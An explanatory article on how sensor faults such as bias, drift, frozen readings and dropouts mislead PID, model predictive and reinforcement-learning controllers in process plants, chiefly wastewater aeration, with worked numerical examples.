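# Sensor faults and recalibration in learned process controllers

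## From process to controller, and the ways a measurement goes wrong

A process controller is a device or program that reads measurements from an industrial plant and adjusts valves, pumps or blowers to keep the plant at its intended operating conditions. In a learned controller, the rule for choosing those adjustments, or the plant model behind the rule, is fitted to data. Every controller depends on instruments, which can give wrong readings when, for example, biofilm grows over a probe or a network connection hangs and leaves an old value in place. The controller receives only the reading, so if the reading is wrong but plausible, the controller keeps acting on it, and the plant can move away from its intended state while the operators' screens show normal conditions. Recalibration is the usual remedy, but it creates another problem because the measurement jumps although nothing in the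 process has changed.

Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues (2021) say in *Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations* that most studies of control systems assume accurate sensors. *Adding realism to simulated measurements and actuators* makes the same point about the simulations engineers use to develop and test control strategies, and proposes a statistical model for generating faults in simulated treatment plants.

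Dissolved oxygen in the aeration tank of a wastewater treatment plant is a good example. Blowers push air through the tank so that bacteria can convert ammonium to nitrate. Too little oxygen lets ammonium through to the river, while too much wastes electricity and carries oxygen into the unaerated zones, where other bacteria can remove nitrate only if oxygen is scarce. Plants therefore hold the concentration near a setpoint, such as 2 milligrams per litre (mg/L).

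### The path of one measurement

The true value is the oxygen concentration in the water, but the sensor measures it at only one spot in a tank that is far from uniform. Samuelsson's thesis, *Sensor Fault Detection and Process Monitoring in Water Resource Recovery Facilities*, draws on experiments at two large Stockholm plants. Samuelsson writes that the best place to measure is rarely an easy place to clean the sensor, so the sensor's location introduces some error. Air bubbles that lodge on the measuring surface can add further error.

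Two types of oxygen sensor are common. In an electrochemical sensor, oxygen passes through a membrane and produces a current at an electrode. An optical sensor shines light on a fluorescent coating, and oxygen weakens the glow. Biofilm grows on both. Samuelsson compared one test sensor of each type with regularly cleaned reference sensors at the Bromma plant for seven months. The optical sensor drifted high and the electrochemical one mostly low. Because only one sensor of each type was tested, the direction of drift may depend on the make rather than the technology, and an earlier experiment by Andersson and Hallgren found that an optical sensor drifted low. Cleaning also affected the readings at Bromma, where an automatic system blew compressed air over each sensor every two hours and each burst briefly raised the reading.

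The raw signal goes to an electronic transmitter, which converts it to a concentration. The transmitter applies the zero and slope stored at the last calibration, corrects for temperature, smooths the result and sends it on, often as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA). If the range is 0 to 10 mg/L, the transmitter sends a concentration of 2 mg/L as 7.2 mA. A wrong stored slope distorts every later reading, and heavy smoothing delays the readings. Some transmitters hold their last output during a cleaning cycle. This removes the false rise, but the value is briefly out of date.

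The current then goes to the distributed control system (DCS), the plant computer system that reads the instruments, runs the basic control loops and raises alarms. The DCS converts the current back into mg/L using its own copy of the range. If a technician fits a new transmitter with a range of 0 to 20 mg/L and nobody updates the range in the DCS, the same 2 mg/L arrives as 5.6 mA and the DCS displays 1.0. The DCS may also filter the value or clip it to limits, and it attaches a quality status (good, uncertain or bad) that different systems handle differently. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) shows the usual layers of control in a processing plant, with basic loops in the DCS acting every second, a predictive controller above them acting every minute, and economic optimisers acting every hour or every day.

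A learned controller often runs on a separate computer and gets its inputs from a data server, a program that republishes DCS values over the plant network. The server reads values at its own interval and may skip changes below a set size. After a lost connection, it may keep supplying the last number it received, known as a stale value. A program that requests only the number does not receive its timestamp or quality status. The controller's input code then rescales the number to the range used in training, clips extremes and fills any gaps.

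The DCS also sends plant measurements to the historian, a database that stores them over time, usually in compressed form. Engineers commonly take training data from the historian, so a controller may train on the stored signal and then operate on the live one.

Yang, Behzadian and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI-based techniques for anomaly management in wastewater treatment plants*, list sensor faults separately from communication errors. They report that sensor faults typically cause data errors and false alarms, while communication errors typically cause loss of automation. This division suits a maintenance department better than a controller, because a hung connection can keep delivering a normal-looking oxygen value.

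### The fault types

One formula covers most of what can happen along this path:

measurement(t) = (1 + gain error) × true value(t) + bias(t) + noise(t)

A healthy instrument has no gain error, no bias and little noise. In the table, the true concentration rises from 1.0 to 2.5 mg/L and then falls over six readings, with the noise set to zero.

| Fault | What changes | Six readings (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
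| None | nothing | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 |
| Bias | bias stays at +0.5 | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 |
| Drift | bias starts at zero and grows by 0.1 per reading | 1.0, 1.6, 2.2, 2.8, 2.4, 2.0 |
| Wrong gain | gain error is 0.4 | 1.4, 2.1, 2.8, 3.5, 2.8, 2.1 |
| Frozen value | the output stops moving at the third reading | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Spike | bias is +6.5 for one reading | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 9.0, 2.0, 1.5 |
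| Dropout | two readings never arrive | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, none, none, 1.5 |

By the sixth reading, bias and drift have produced the same error, and only the earlier readings distinguish them. A wrong gain stretches the signal as well as shifting it, so a true swing of 1.5 mg/L becomes 2.1 mg/L. A frozen value fits the formula with a gain error of −1 and a bias equal to the stuck number, so the measurement no longer depends on the true value. The formula does not cover a dropout, because its effect depends on the number that some system along the path substitutes for the missing reading.

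Samuelsson expects a single real fault to show several of these symptoms at once, and notes that researchers have done little work to match faults to symptoms.

*Data Driven Detection of Different Dissolved Oxygen Sensor Faults for Improving Operation* (Luca, Simon-Várhelyi and colleagues, 2021) offers a starting point for realistic fault sizes. The team simulated a municipal plant that controls dissolved oxygen at 2 mg/L and passed each faulty value to the controller as its measurement. Their bias was +1.5 mg/L. Their wrong gain multiplied the true value by 1.4 and came in gradually, with a time constant of 0.3 days. The frozen sensor showed 2.2 mg/L, and a complete failure showed either 0.1 or 6 mg/L, the ends of the calibration range. They also simulated a loss of accuracy as a large noise term. Samuelsson and colleagues chose a smaller bias of ±1 mg/L in their simulations and tied it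 to field data. An electrochemical sensor without manual cleaning reached a bias of about −1 mg/L after a month, and an optical one reached about +1 mg/L after 14 days. A bias of 1.5 mg/L is therefore large but possible, and the optical sensor's bias at Bromma exceeded 2 mg/L in several of the test periods.

### What a conventional controller does with the number

Most basic loops use a PID controller. It computes the error e = setpoint − measurement and sets the actuator according to

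output = K × (e + (1/Tᵢ) × accumulated e + T_d × rate of change of e)

where K, Tᵢ and T_d are tuning constants. The accumulated term provides integral action. As long as any error remains the sum keeps growing, and the actuator keeps moving until the measurement equals the setpoint. Many loops, including the oxygen loop of Luca and colleagues, omit the rate-of-change term and go by the name PI. The formula contains no true value, only the measurement.

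Model predictive control (MPC) handles several variables together. Qin and Badgwell sort them into controlled variables, which the controller keeps at targets or within limits; manipulated variables, which it moves; and disturbance variables, which affect the process but cannot be moved by the controller. In the aeration tank, the controlled variables could be oxygen and outgoing ammonium, the manipulated variable could be air flow, and the disturbance variable could be the incoming load. At each step, the MPC uses a model to predict the controlled variables over a future period and computes the best sequence of moves. It carries out only the first move, then repeats the calculation at the next step with new measurements.

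No model is exact, so the MPC needs a way to bring its predictions back to the plant. Seborg and colleagues (2011), in the textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control*, give the common method, a prediction correction:

d = measurement now − model prediction for now

The controller adds d, the measurement minus the model's prediction for the present moment, to every future prediction. If the model predicted 2.0 mg/L and the measurement is 2.5, d is +0.5. Predictions of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 for the coming minutes become 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7, so the controller cuts the air. As Seborg and colleagues explain, adding d amounts to assuming that a disturbance has shifted the process output and will stay constant over the whole prediction. If biofilm on the sensor caused the 0.5 mg/L difference, that assumption is false and cutting the air is a mistake.

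### Where learning enters

Data-fitted functions can take four places in this structure, and a faulty measurement has a different way in at each.

In the most direct arrangement, a policy moves the actuators itself. A policy is a function from the controller's inputs to its actions. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm finds the policy by trial and error, mostly against a simulator, to keep a penalty accumulated over time low. Such a policy has run a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, report that many research designs keep the PID controller and add learning to it, for example by building the PID structure into the policy's network. They also describe a simulated polymerisation controller whose inputs include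 past measurements, to compensate for delays in the process. With such inputs, a single spike in a measurement remains among the policy's inputs until it leaves the stored window.

A policy can also work one layer higher, choosing setpoints for lower loops to follow. Bloor and colleagues cite a design in which a learned policy schedules setpoints for economic gain and an MPC below it enforces the constraints. Aeration control often uses the same layered structure without learning. In the Stockholm plant that Samuelsson and colleagues simulated, an ammonium controller sets the oxygen setpoint, between 1.0 and 3.8 mg/L, for three oxygen loops. If a policy replaced the ammonium controller, a faulty ammonium reading would still produce a wrong setpoint, and a faulty oxygen reading would still make the lower loop miss its setpoint even when that setpoint was right.

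In the third arrangement the controller is still an MPC, but a fitted model, such as a neural network, makes the predictions. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) warn in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that data-driven models may not be reliable far outside the conditions of their training data. They also describe hybrid models, in which a fitted part learns the difference between a physical model's predictions and plant observations, then uses it to correct the predictions. If an instrument read 0.5 mg/L high throughout the training period, its error would contribute to that difference, and the fitted part would reproduce the error as if it were part of the plant's chemistry.

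The last place is the soft sensor, a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity, such as product quality, from easier measurements like temperature and flow. Lawrence and colleagues judge that soft sensing has spread further in industry than any other use of machine learning, with refineries, steel plants, polymer makers and cement works as the main users. A soft sensor can feed a PID loop, an MPC or a policy. Because its output is calculated, it has no probe of its own to clean, and a fault in any of its input instruments carries through to the estimate.

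### Silent faults

A fault is silent when the measurement is wrong but lies within the instrument's range, carries a good quality status and trips no alarm. The spike to 9.0 in the table would probably set off a high alarm, and a dropout normally turns the quality status bad unless some system fills the gap first. Bias, drift and wrong gain stay silent as long as the reading looks like a plausible concentration. The frozen 2.2 mg/L that Luca and colleagues simulated is so close to the setpoint of 2 that an ordinary high or low alarm on oxygen would miss it, but their statistical model of twenty simulated variables from the plant's final settling tank flagged the fault after about an hour and a half.

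Whether a sensor fault goes unnoticed depends on the alarm settings as well as on the fault. An oxygen sensor that fails and reads 0.1 mg/L shows a concentration that is possible in a badly overloaded tank. A low-oxygen alarm set at 0.5 mg/L would alert the operators, but to low oxygen rather than a broken sensor. Without that alarm, they would get no more warning than they would of a slow drift.

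In 2014, Samuelsson interviewed eight engineers, managers and instrument technicians at Swedish wastewater utilities. Two of the recurring questions were whether anyone can detect a fault in a sensor that shows a reasonable value, and whether anyone can tell sensor faults from process disturbances.

### A wrong measurement or a changed process

Samuelsson's own answer to the second question is that the distinction is difficult and commonly impossible. A simple oxygen balance shows why. The concentration C in the tank changes according to

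dC/dt = k × (C_sat − C) − r

where k is the oxygen transfer coefficient, which rises with the air flow, C_sat is the concentration at which the water can take up no more oxygen, and r is the rate at which the bacteria consume it. Take C_sat = 9 mg/L, r = 70 mg/L per hour and a steady concentration of 2 mg/L. The balance then requires k = 10 per hour.

If the sensor develops a bias of +0.5 mg/L, the controller reduces the air until the measurement returns to 2.0, which leaves the true concentration at 1.5. With the bacteria still consuming 70, the new balance gives k = 70/7.5, or about 9.3. In a plant with a perfect sensor, a weaker load that lowers consumption to 65.3 also makes the controller reduce the air. The true concentration there settles at 2.0 and k at 65.3/7, again about 9.3. Both plants record an oxygen value of 2.0 and a transfer coefficient 7 per cent lower than before, but the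 plant with the biased sensor is short of oxygen.

The match does not depend on the chosen numbers or on steady conditions. No instrument in this loop measures the consumption rate r, so for any recorded history of oxygen and air flow, one can solve the equation for the rate that would have produced exactly that history with a faultless sensor. More data of the same kind therefore cannot show whether the sensor is faulty. That requires information from outside the loop, such as a second oxygen sensor, a laboratory sample, or knowledge that the required consumption rate is biologically absurd.

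Control theory can model the two causes separately. *Offset-free MPC explained*, by Pannocchia, Gabiccini and Artoni, puts one disturbance in the equation for the process state and another in the equation for the measured output. The simple prediction correction d combines them into a single number. A policy without outside information can't distinguish them either, because it returns the same action for the same inputs whatever caused them. Methods that keep adapting during operation face the same problem over a longer period. Bloor and colleagues describe a scheme in which a learning agent continually updates the model inside an MPC to follow changes such as a catalyst losing its activity. A product analyzer whose readings slowly drift downward could lead to the same updates.

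Both causes can act together. Samuelsson shows ten weeks of ammonium data from Bromma that begin around midsummer, when many residents leave the city on holiday and the load on the plant really falls. Over the same weeks, the online ammonium sensor drifted away from the weekly laboratory averages. After staff recalibrated it, a similar drift began.

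## How a faulty measurement changes a learned controller's actions

How far a wrong reading changes a learned controller's actions depends on how strongly its policy responds to that reading. For a small error, the effect is approximately

change in action ≈ sensitivity × measurement error

A policy's sensitivity to an input is how much its action changes for each unit of change in that input while the other inputs stay the same (the partial derivative of the policy). If a policy closes an air valve by 4 per cent for each extra 1 mg/L of measured oxygen, a bias of +0.5 mg/L makes it close the valve about 2 per cent too far. When several measurements are wrong at once, the effects of the errors add up, or cancel if they have opposite signs.

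Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, prove a long-run version of this rule for sensors that cut out at random and leave a zero in place of the reading. Their upper limit on the expected loss of reward is

expected loss ≤ [L_π × L_Q / (1 − γ)] × sum over all sensors of (share of time failed × average size of signal)

Here L_π is the policy's greatest sensitivity, L_Q is the most that future reward can change per unit of change in the action, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula includes the size of the signal because replacing a signal with zero creates an error as large as the signal. The central step of the proof also holds for a bias, with the size of the bias in place of the size of the signal. The formula uses the steepest slopes anywhere, so it describes a worst case, and the real loss may be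 far smaller. L_Q depends largely on the process, so even a very sensitive policy loses little if the process barely reacts to the action.

### Operating point and saturation

A neural network's sensitivity to each input changes with the operating point, often for good reason, whereas a linear controller's is constant. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain that the right PID constants for a nonlinear process depend on where it is operating. In their policy for a simulated chemical reactor, a network sets these constants and a PID formula computes the action.

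In such a design, a wrong reading can affect the output through both the control error and the constants. Suppose the setpoint is 70 °C, the true temperature is 60 °C and the network sets K to 2, so the proportional term is 20 per cent. A reading that is 1 °C too high reduces the control error from 10 to 9, and the output falls to 18 per cent if K stays the same. If the network raises K to 2.2 at 61 °C, the output is 19.8 per cent and the effect of the fault almost disappears. If it lowers K to 1.8, the output is 16.2 per cent and the effect nearly doubles. An engineer who tests the response to a sensor error at one operating point can't assume the same response at another.

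The rule is also less reliable for large errors, because a spike can move an input across regions with different slopes, or beyond the training range, where the data don't constrain the slope.

Actuator limits can hide a sensor error. Designers usually keep a policy's output within the actuator's range, either by clipping it or by passing it through a function that flattens out at both ends. For example, a policy might open a heating valve by 2 percentage points for each 1 °C drop in measured temperature. If the thermometer reads 5 °C too low, the policy tries to open the valve by another 10 points, but a valve that is already 97 per cent open can move only 3. An engineer looking at the valve position would see a small change. When the heat demand falls and the correct position is 80 per cent, the same fault opens the valve to 90 per cent.

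### How training divides weight between sensors

Suppose a vessel has two thermometers, A and B, and a linear policy closes the heating valve by 2 per cent for each degree that a weighted average of their readings rises. If A and B agreed throughout training, the data determine only the sum of the weights. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same actions on the training data, and therefore the same fit or reward, but different pairs give different actions once the thermometers disagree. The table shows how far the valve closes when a thermometer reads 5 °C too high.

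| Weights on A and B | Only A is wrong | Only B is wrong | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 15% | −5% (opens) | 10% |

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, an error in thermometer A moves the valve by 0.9 × 2 × 5 = 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent with equal weights. The same error in B moves it by only 1 per cent. If the two thermometers are equally likely to fail, the average movement is 5 per cent for both splits, but the largest possible movement is greater with the uneven split.

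Details unrelated to reliability can determine the split between A and B. One is input scale. If the input code multiplies A by a factor three times larger than B's, gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts each weight in small steps) moves A's weight three times as fast. A's scaled reading is also three times as large, so in a linear policy that starts from zero weights, A ends up with nine times B's influence, a split of 0.9 to 0.1. Noise can produce the same result. A least-squares fit gives each sensor a weight inversely proportional to its noise variance, although a sensor with little noise won't necessarily stay accurate. If B's random noise has three times the standard deviation of A's, the split is again about 0.9 to 0.1.

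A common training option, a penalty on squared weights, favours the equal split because 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than 0.9² + 0.1². This works as intended only if the inputs have the same scale. A neural network could also contain a term that depends on the difference between A and B. That difference was zero throughout training, so the data would not constrain the term. The 9 per cent in the example is exact for the linear policy but only a guess for a network.

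A controller that uses fewer inputs is exposed to fewer sensor faults. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) compares a learned model that relies on a sparse set of inputs with a baseline model in two simulated robot tasks. When one state variable stopped updating, performance with the sparse model degraded less, by 1.6 per cent in balancing a pole on a cart and 6.1 per cent in pushing an object. The paper suggests sparsity as a possible explanation. A sparse model would do worse if the failed sensor were one of the few it depended on. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) spreads that risk by giving each of several networks a different random subset of the inputs.

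### From one wrong action to the next reading

In a running plant, each wrong action changes the process, which then changes the next reading. In the following invented example, all temperatures are deviations from the setpoint. Left alone, a deviation shrinks to 80 per cent of its size at each step, and each extra 1 per cent of valve opening adds 0.1 °C by the next step. The policy has no memory or integral action, and closes the valve by 2 per cent for each degree above the setpoint. The table shows the effects of a lasting bias of +5 °C and a single spike of +10 °C.

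| Step | Bias: true, reading (°C) | Bias: valve change | Spike: true, reading (°C) | Spike: valve change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0, +5.0 | −10.0% | 0.0, +10.0 | −20.0% |
| 1 | −1.0, +4.0 | −8.0% | −2.0, −2.0 | +4.0% |
| 2 | −1.6, +3.4 | −6.8% | −1.2, −1.2 | +2.4% |
| 3 | −2.0, +3.0 | −6.1% | −0.7, −0.7 | +1.4% |

Under the bias, the vessel cools and the reading moves back towards the setpoint, so the fault is most visible at the start, when the reading is furthest from the setpoint. The spike causes one wrong action. From step 1 the reading is correct, and the policy is correcting the real temperature error that action caused.

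Drift is harder to notice. If the error grows by 0.5 °C per step, it also reaches 5 °C after ten steps, but by then the vessel has cooled by 1.9 °C, so the reading is only 3.1 °C above the setpoint. The valve never moves by more than 1 per cent in a single step. If the reading instead freezes at the setpoint while a cold feed removes 1 °C at every step, the vessel ends up 5 °C too cold. With a working sensor, it would have been at most 2.5 °C too cold.

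#### A policy with memory

If the policy in the example acts on the average of the last four readings, the spike closes the valve by only 5 per cent at first, but it distorts the action for three more steps. The vessel is coldest after four steps, at 1.3 °C below the setpoint. With the memoryless policy, it is coldest after one step, at 2.0 °C below. Averaging only delays the full effect of a bias, because after four steps all the readings in the average are biased. A policy that responds to the change between successive readings reacts to the onset of a bias as if the vessel had suddenly heated up, and then the false signal fades. For this policy, drift produces at most a slight upward trend, and a frozen sensor looks the same as a perfectly steady process.

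Memory can also help, because past readings carry information about a missing one. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues trained eight kinds of policy on four simulated robot tasks in which each sensor worked about 60 per cent of the time. The memoryless network lost the most reward on average. A transformer, a network that can draw directly on any reading in a stored window, did best on all four tasks. Most policies that compress the past into a running internal state did little better than the memoryless one. When all sensors worked, the memoryless network often did best.

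*From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) reports a more favourable result for running internal states. Success in a simulated cooperative task fell only from 91.4 to 85.2 per cent when zeros replaced one agent's audio signal in half the steps. The agent's model carried its estimate forward until the audio returned, while a memoryless version failed. Both experiments concern missing signals, and Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also gave their policies a flag for each failed sensor. A policy whose sensor has an undetected bias gets no flag, and every reading it stores contains the error.

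#### An MPC with a learned model

In an MPC, the fault can affect both the starting point of the predictions and the correction d added to them. Suppose a fitted model matches the process in the example exactly and starts each prediction from the latest reading. When the bias of +5 °C appears, the model has predicted a reading of 0, so d is 5. The MPC then adds 5 to predictions that already start 5 °C too high, and it overreacts for one step. At the next step d falls to 1 and stays there, because predictions that start from the biased reading already include most of the bias. A real heat source that added 1 °C per step would give the same d, so an operator can't determine the size or nature of the fault from d.

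The other faults affect the correction d differently. A spike of +10 °C makes d +10 and then −8, because the model predicts that most of the false temperature rise will persist, and the MPC may move the valve one way and then the other. Under the drift of 0.5 °C per step, d starts at 0.5 and reaches only 1.4 after ten steps. With a frozen reading of +1 °C, d cancels the predicted effect of every valve move. An MPC designed to reach the setpoint at the next step would close the valve by another 10 per cent at each step until it reached a limit.

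A learned model only approximates its process, and its sensitivity to each past reading depends on how it was fitted. Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, traced faults through a planner that works much like an MPC. A simulated robot had to move a drawer using camera images. A learned model predicted the results of 300 candidate action sequences, and the planner ranked them. Lee and Zhang replaced either the newest stored image with the one before it or an older image with a still older one. The two faults changed the model's internal representation of the history by almost the same amount, 0.79 times the change in a normal step. With the stale newest image, 57 per cent of that difference remained in the predicted future, and the plan that ranked best with correct images dropped to a median rank of 19. With the stale older image, only 4 per cent remained and the median rank stayed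 at 1. The size of an input error is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows how much the model depends on that input.

Most evidence from industrial data comes from forecasting models without a controller attached. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) added eight kinds of simulated fault to the inputs of models trained on four real data sets. In one task, the models predicted a wind turbine's power for the next six hours from 96 hours of readings on 65 channels. Two network designs were slightly more accurate on clean data than a recurrent network called a GRU, but the GRU had the lowest error when each design was tested under the fault that affected it most. An engineer who chose a model for an MPC by its accuracy on clean data could therefore pick one that is more sensitive to faults.

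The most damaging type of fault depended on what the model had to forecast. Random noise was generally the worst for models with a single target, while frozen and missing inputs were the worst for models that had to forecast every channel. Windmann and colleagues tested seven forecasting methods on data from an electricity transformer. In 96-hour forecasts, all seven methods were most vulnerable to frozen or missing inputs when forecasting all seven channels, and to wrong values when forecasting only oil temperature. The fault sizes were standard settings rather than field measurements, so the ranking may not carry over to a plant.

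*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) reports results from a learned model of a wastewater plant over 64 test windows. A short outage of one sensor raised the error in predicted ammonium by 2.2 per cent, and a longer outage of two sensors raised it by 5.1 per cent. These increases are small, but the readings were missing rather than wrong, and wrong readings could have raised the error more.

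### Tests with the loop closed

Few experiments give a learned controller a lasting sensor error and measure how the controlled system behaves. The clearest comparison of noise with bias is in *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025), in which a reinforcement-learning agent turned a simulated satellite using gyroscope readings. The agent coped with random noise of 0.1 degrees per second but performed badly when the gyroscope had an error that stayed constant within each training episode and changed between episodes. Under drift, it worked only when the parameter setting the drift's size was reduced to 0.0001 degrees per second. That is far smaller than the noise figure, though the two aren't directly comparable because drift accumulates. The policy can't learn a fixed correction for a constant error that differs in every episode, whereas random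 noise partly averages out as the satellite turns.

The results of two broader comparisons of controllers do not show how a learned controller handles a biased sensor. Ahmed, Khorasgani and Biswas (2020), in *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control*, found that reinforcement learning was more robust than model predictive control in balancing the fuel tanks of a simulated cargo aircraft, but the faults were leaks and the sensor error was random noise. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, also included measurement noise in tests of four learned controllers and a classical one. They report that the learned controllers stayed stable under a combination of actuator limits and unmodelled dynamics that destabilised the classical one.

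The test closest to a chemical plant used a simulated batch process. In *Robust Predictable Control (RPC) for Optimizing Fed-Batch Penicillin Production*, Simethy, Bauer and colleagues trained an agent on a detailed simulation of an industrial penicillin fermenter. The agent received nine measurements, including dissolved oxygen, pH and penicillin concentration, and every hour it set six quantities, such as the sugar and air flows. The training method limits how much information the agent can take from the measurements, which pushes it to rely on its own predictions.

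Simethy and colleagues trained the agent without disturbances, then switched on all the simulator's faults in a single batch. The yield fell but stayed well above the required minimum of 2,000 kg, and the agent broke no operating limits. This is encouraging, but the test combined sensor faults with process faults, so it is unclear how much of the lost yield came from wrong measurements. A batch also ends after 230 hours, so a slow drift has less time to build up than in a continuous plant.

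A field test in homes shows that two sensors can mislead a learned controller even when neither has failed. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), both controllers read the temperature of the air returning to the heating and cooling unit, but could act only by changing the thermostat's setpoint. The thermostat used its own, coarser sensor and often stopped the equipment early. The learned policy overpredicted energy use. Because the policy kept learning during operation, the mismatch also entered its training data, which linked its commands to results that the thermostat had kept the equipment from producing.

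### When wrong actions leave the process almost unchanged

The best evidence that sensor faults do not always matter comes from a simulation by Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*. The controller was a simple threshold rule, not a learned policy. It managed four simulated buildings with 20 zones and raised ventilation by 80 per cent whenever measured carbon dioxide (CO2) reached 1,000 parts per million. Each run covered 30 days in 15-minute steps. Saad Saoud compared this controller with an oracle, an otherwise identical controller that received the true CO2 value. Both faced the same occupancy, weather and random disturbances in each run, so any difference between them came from the sensors.

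With normal drift and noise, the two controllers chose different actions in 2.59 per cent of steps. At eight times the normal drift, this rose to 7.0 per cent. The outcomes hardly changed. Energy use rose by about 0.3 per cent, comfort fell by 0.08 points on a scale of 100, and the share of time above 1,000 ppm fell by 0.2 percentage points. For comparison, having no control lowered comfort by 11 points and increased the share of time above the threshold by 7 percentage points.

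Missing data made little difference either. The controller kept its previous action until a new reading arrived, and with 20 per cent of readings missing, disagreement reached only 3.9 per cent. Saad Saoud also tested three sensor-driven controllers under every combination of four levels of drift and four levels of missing data. None of the 48 cases exceeded the limits set in advance for a material difference, which were 10 per cent disagreement, 2 percentage points of time above the CO2 threshold, or one comfort point. The CO2 limit is fairly loose, since 2 points is more than a quarter of the total improvement from control, but the measured gaps at eight times normal drift were far below it.

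Applying a median filter to the last three readings made the decisions worse. Disagreement under normal conditions rose from 2.59 to 6.31 per cent because the filter reacted late each time CO2 crossed the threshold. Comfort fell by about 0.1 points. Combining the filter with a check for impossible jumps and a fall-back on occupancy did no better than the filter alone.

Several features of this setup kept the outcomes similar. Under a threshold rule, a sensor error can change the action only when CO2 is near 1,000 ppm, whereas a smooth learned policy would shift its action slightly at almost every step. The air in each zone also responded slowly, with a time constant of 45 minutes, so a single wrong step had little effect. Most importantly, the drift was a random walk with no preferred direction. At eight times normal drift, 4.1 per cent of steps had unnecessary ventilation and 2.9 per cent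 had too little, and these mistakes largely offset each other.

In the heated vessel, the effect of a sensor error depends heavily on whether the error keeps the same sign. With a constant error of +5 °C, the valve settles 5 per cent too far closed and the vessel 2.5 °C too cold. If the error alternates between +5 and −5 °C at every step, the valve is wrong by more than 11 per cent each time, but the temperature moves by only about 0.6 °C. Judging the controller by its valve errors would therefore make the alternating error look worse, even though the vessel stays much closer to its setpoint.

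The cost of an action error also depends on where the plant is running. Near the best operating point, the cost curve is flat, and the extra cost is roughly

extra cost ≈ ½ × curvature × (action error)²

so a small error costs almost nothing and doubling it quadruples the cost. This protection disappears when the best operating point lies against a limit, as when a treatment plant saves electricity by keeping outgoing ammonium just below its permitted level. There, an error in the wrong direction breaks the limit at once. Optimising controllers, learned or not, often push a plant towards such limits because that is where the savings are.

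In Lee and Zhang's robot experiment, planning errors were also only loosely connected to results. Delaying the camera images by ten steps lowered the best plan to a median rank of 89.5 out of 300, yet the robot succeeded in 66 per cent of tasks, against 60 per cent with correct images. Overexposed images left the best plan at a median rank of 1, but success fell to 50 per cent. With only 50 tasks, all these differences in success are within the statistical uncertainty. The results therefore don't show that delay is harmless, only that a large change in the ranking of plans need not produce a large drop in success.

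Saad Saoud names a lasting calibration bias as the important case still to test. If a CO2 sensor always reads 100 ppm low, a controller with a threshold of 1,000 ppm doesn't ventilate until the true level reaches 1,100 ppm. Apart from the effects of noise, every wrong decision is then a failure to ventilate, so the errors don't cancel out.

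## Why feedback hides a biased measurement

The lasting calibration bias that Saad Saoud left untested has a simple effect on any controller with integral action. The measurement is the true value plus the bias b, and once the loop has settled it equals the setpoint r:

true value + b = r, so true value = r − b

With an oxygen setpoint of 2.0 mg/L and a sensor bias of +0.5 mg/L, the oxygen in the tank settles at 1.5 mg/L while the display shows 2.0. If the bias appears suddenly, the displayed trend has a bump and then flattens again, but a slow drift leaves no bump. For a setpoint r, a bias b and a gain error g, the true value settles at (r − b)/(1 + g). If an ammonium sensor has no bias but has lost a fifth of its gain (g = −0.2), the outgoing ammonium settles at 1.25 mg/L when the setpoint is 1.0.

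These formulas don't depend on the controller's tuning or the process dynamics, as long as the loop is stable and the actuator has room to move. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults For a PEM Electrolyzer* (Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a device that splits water with an electric current. Hydrogen output is proportional to the current, so the controller holds the current at a setpoint. The current sensor developed an error of +2 A in one simulation and −4 A in another. Both times the measured current followed the setpoint and the true current did not. For the paper's three-cell stack, a 2 A shortfall would reduce hydrogen output by about 0.2 grams an hour.

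Their controller uses recent readings to estimate the combined effect of everything unknown about the process, then cancels that effect. This removes a lasting control error just as integral action does, although the controller has no explicit integral term.

### Policies without integral action

A network that maps the latest readings straight to a valve position usually has no integral action. Near one operating point it behaves like proportional feedback, and the loop gain L measures its strength. If the reading rises by 1 mg/L and stays there, the controller's response eventually lowers the true value by L mg/L. A bias b therefore has to satisfy

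change in true value = −L × (change in true value + b)

which gives

change in true value = −b × L/(1 + L)

change in reading = b/(1 + L)

With a loop gain of 4 and a bias of +0.5 mg/L, the true oxygen concentration falls by 0.4 mg/L, but the display rises by only 0.1 mg/L. The table gives the settled values for several loop gains in a tank that starts at 2.0 mg/L.

| Loop gain | True oxygen (mg/L) | Displayed oxygen (mg/L) |
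|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| 9 | 1.55 | 2.05 |
| Integral action | 1.50 | 2.00 |

The heated vessel in the previous section had a loop gain of 1, so a bias of +5 °C left it 2.5 °C too cold.

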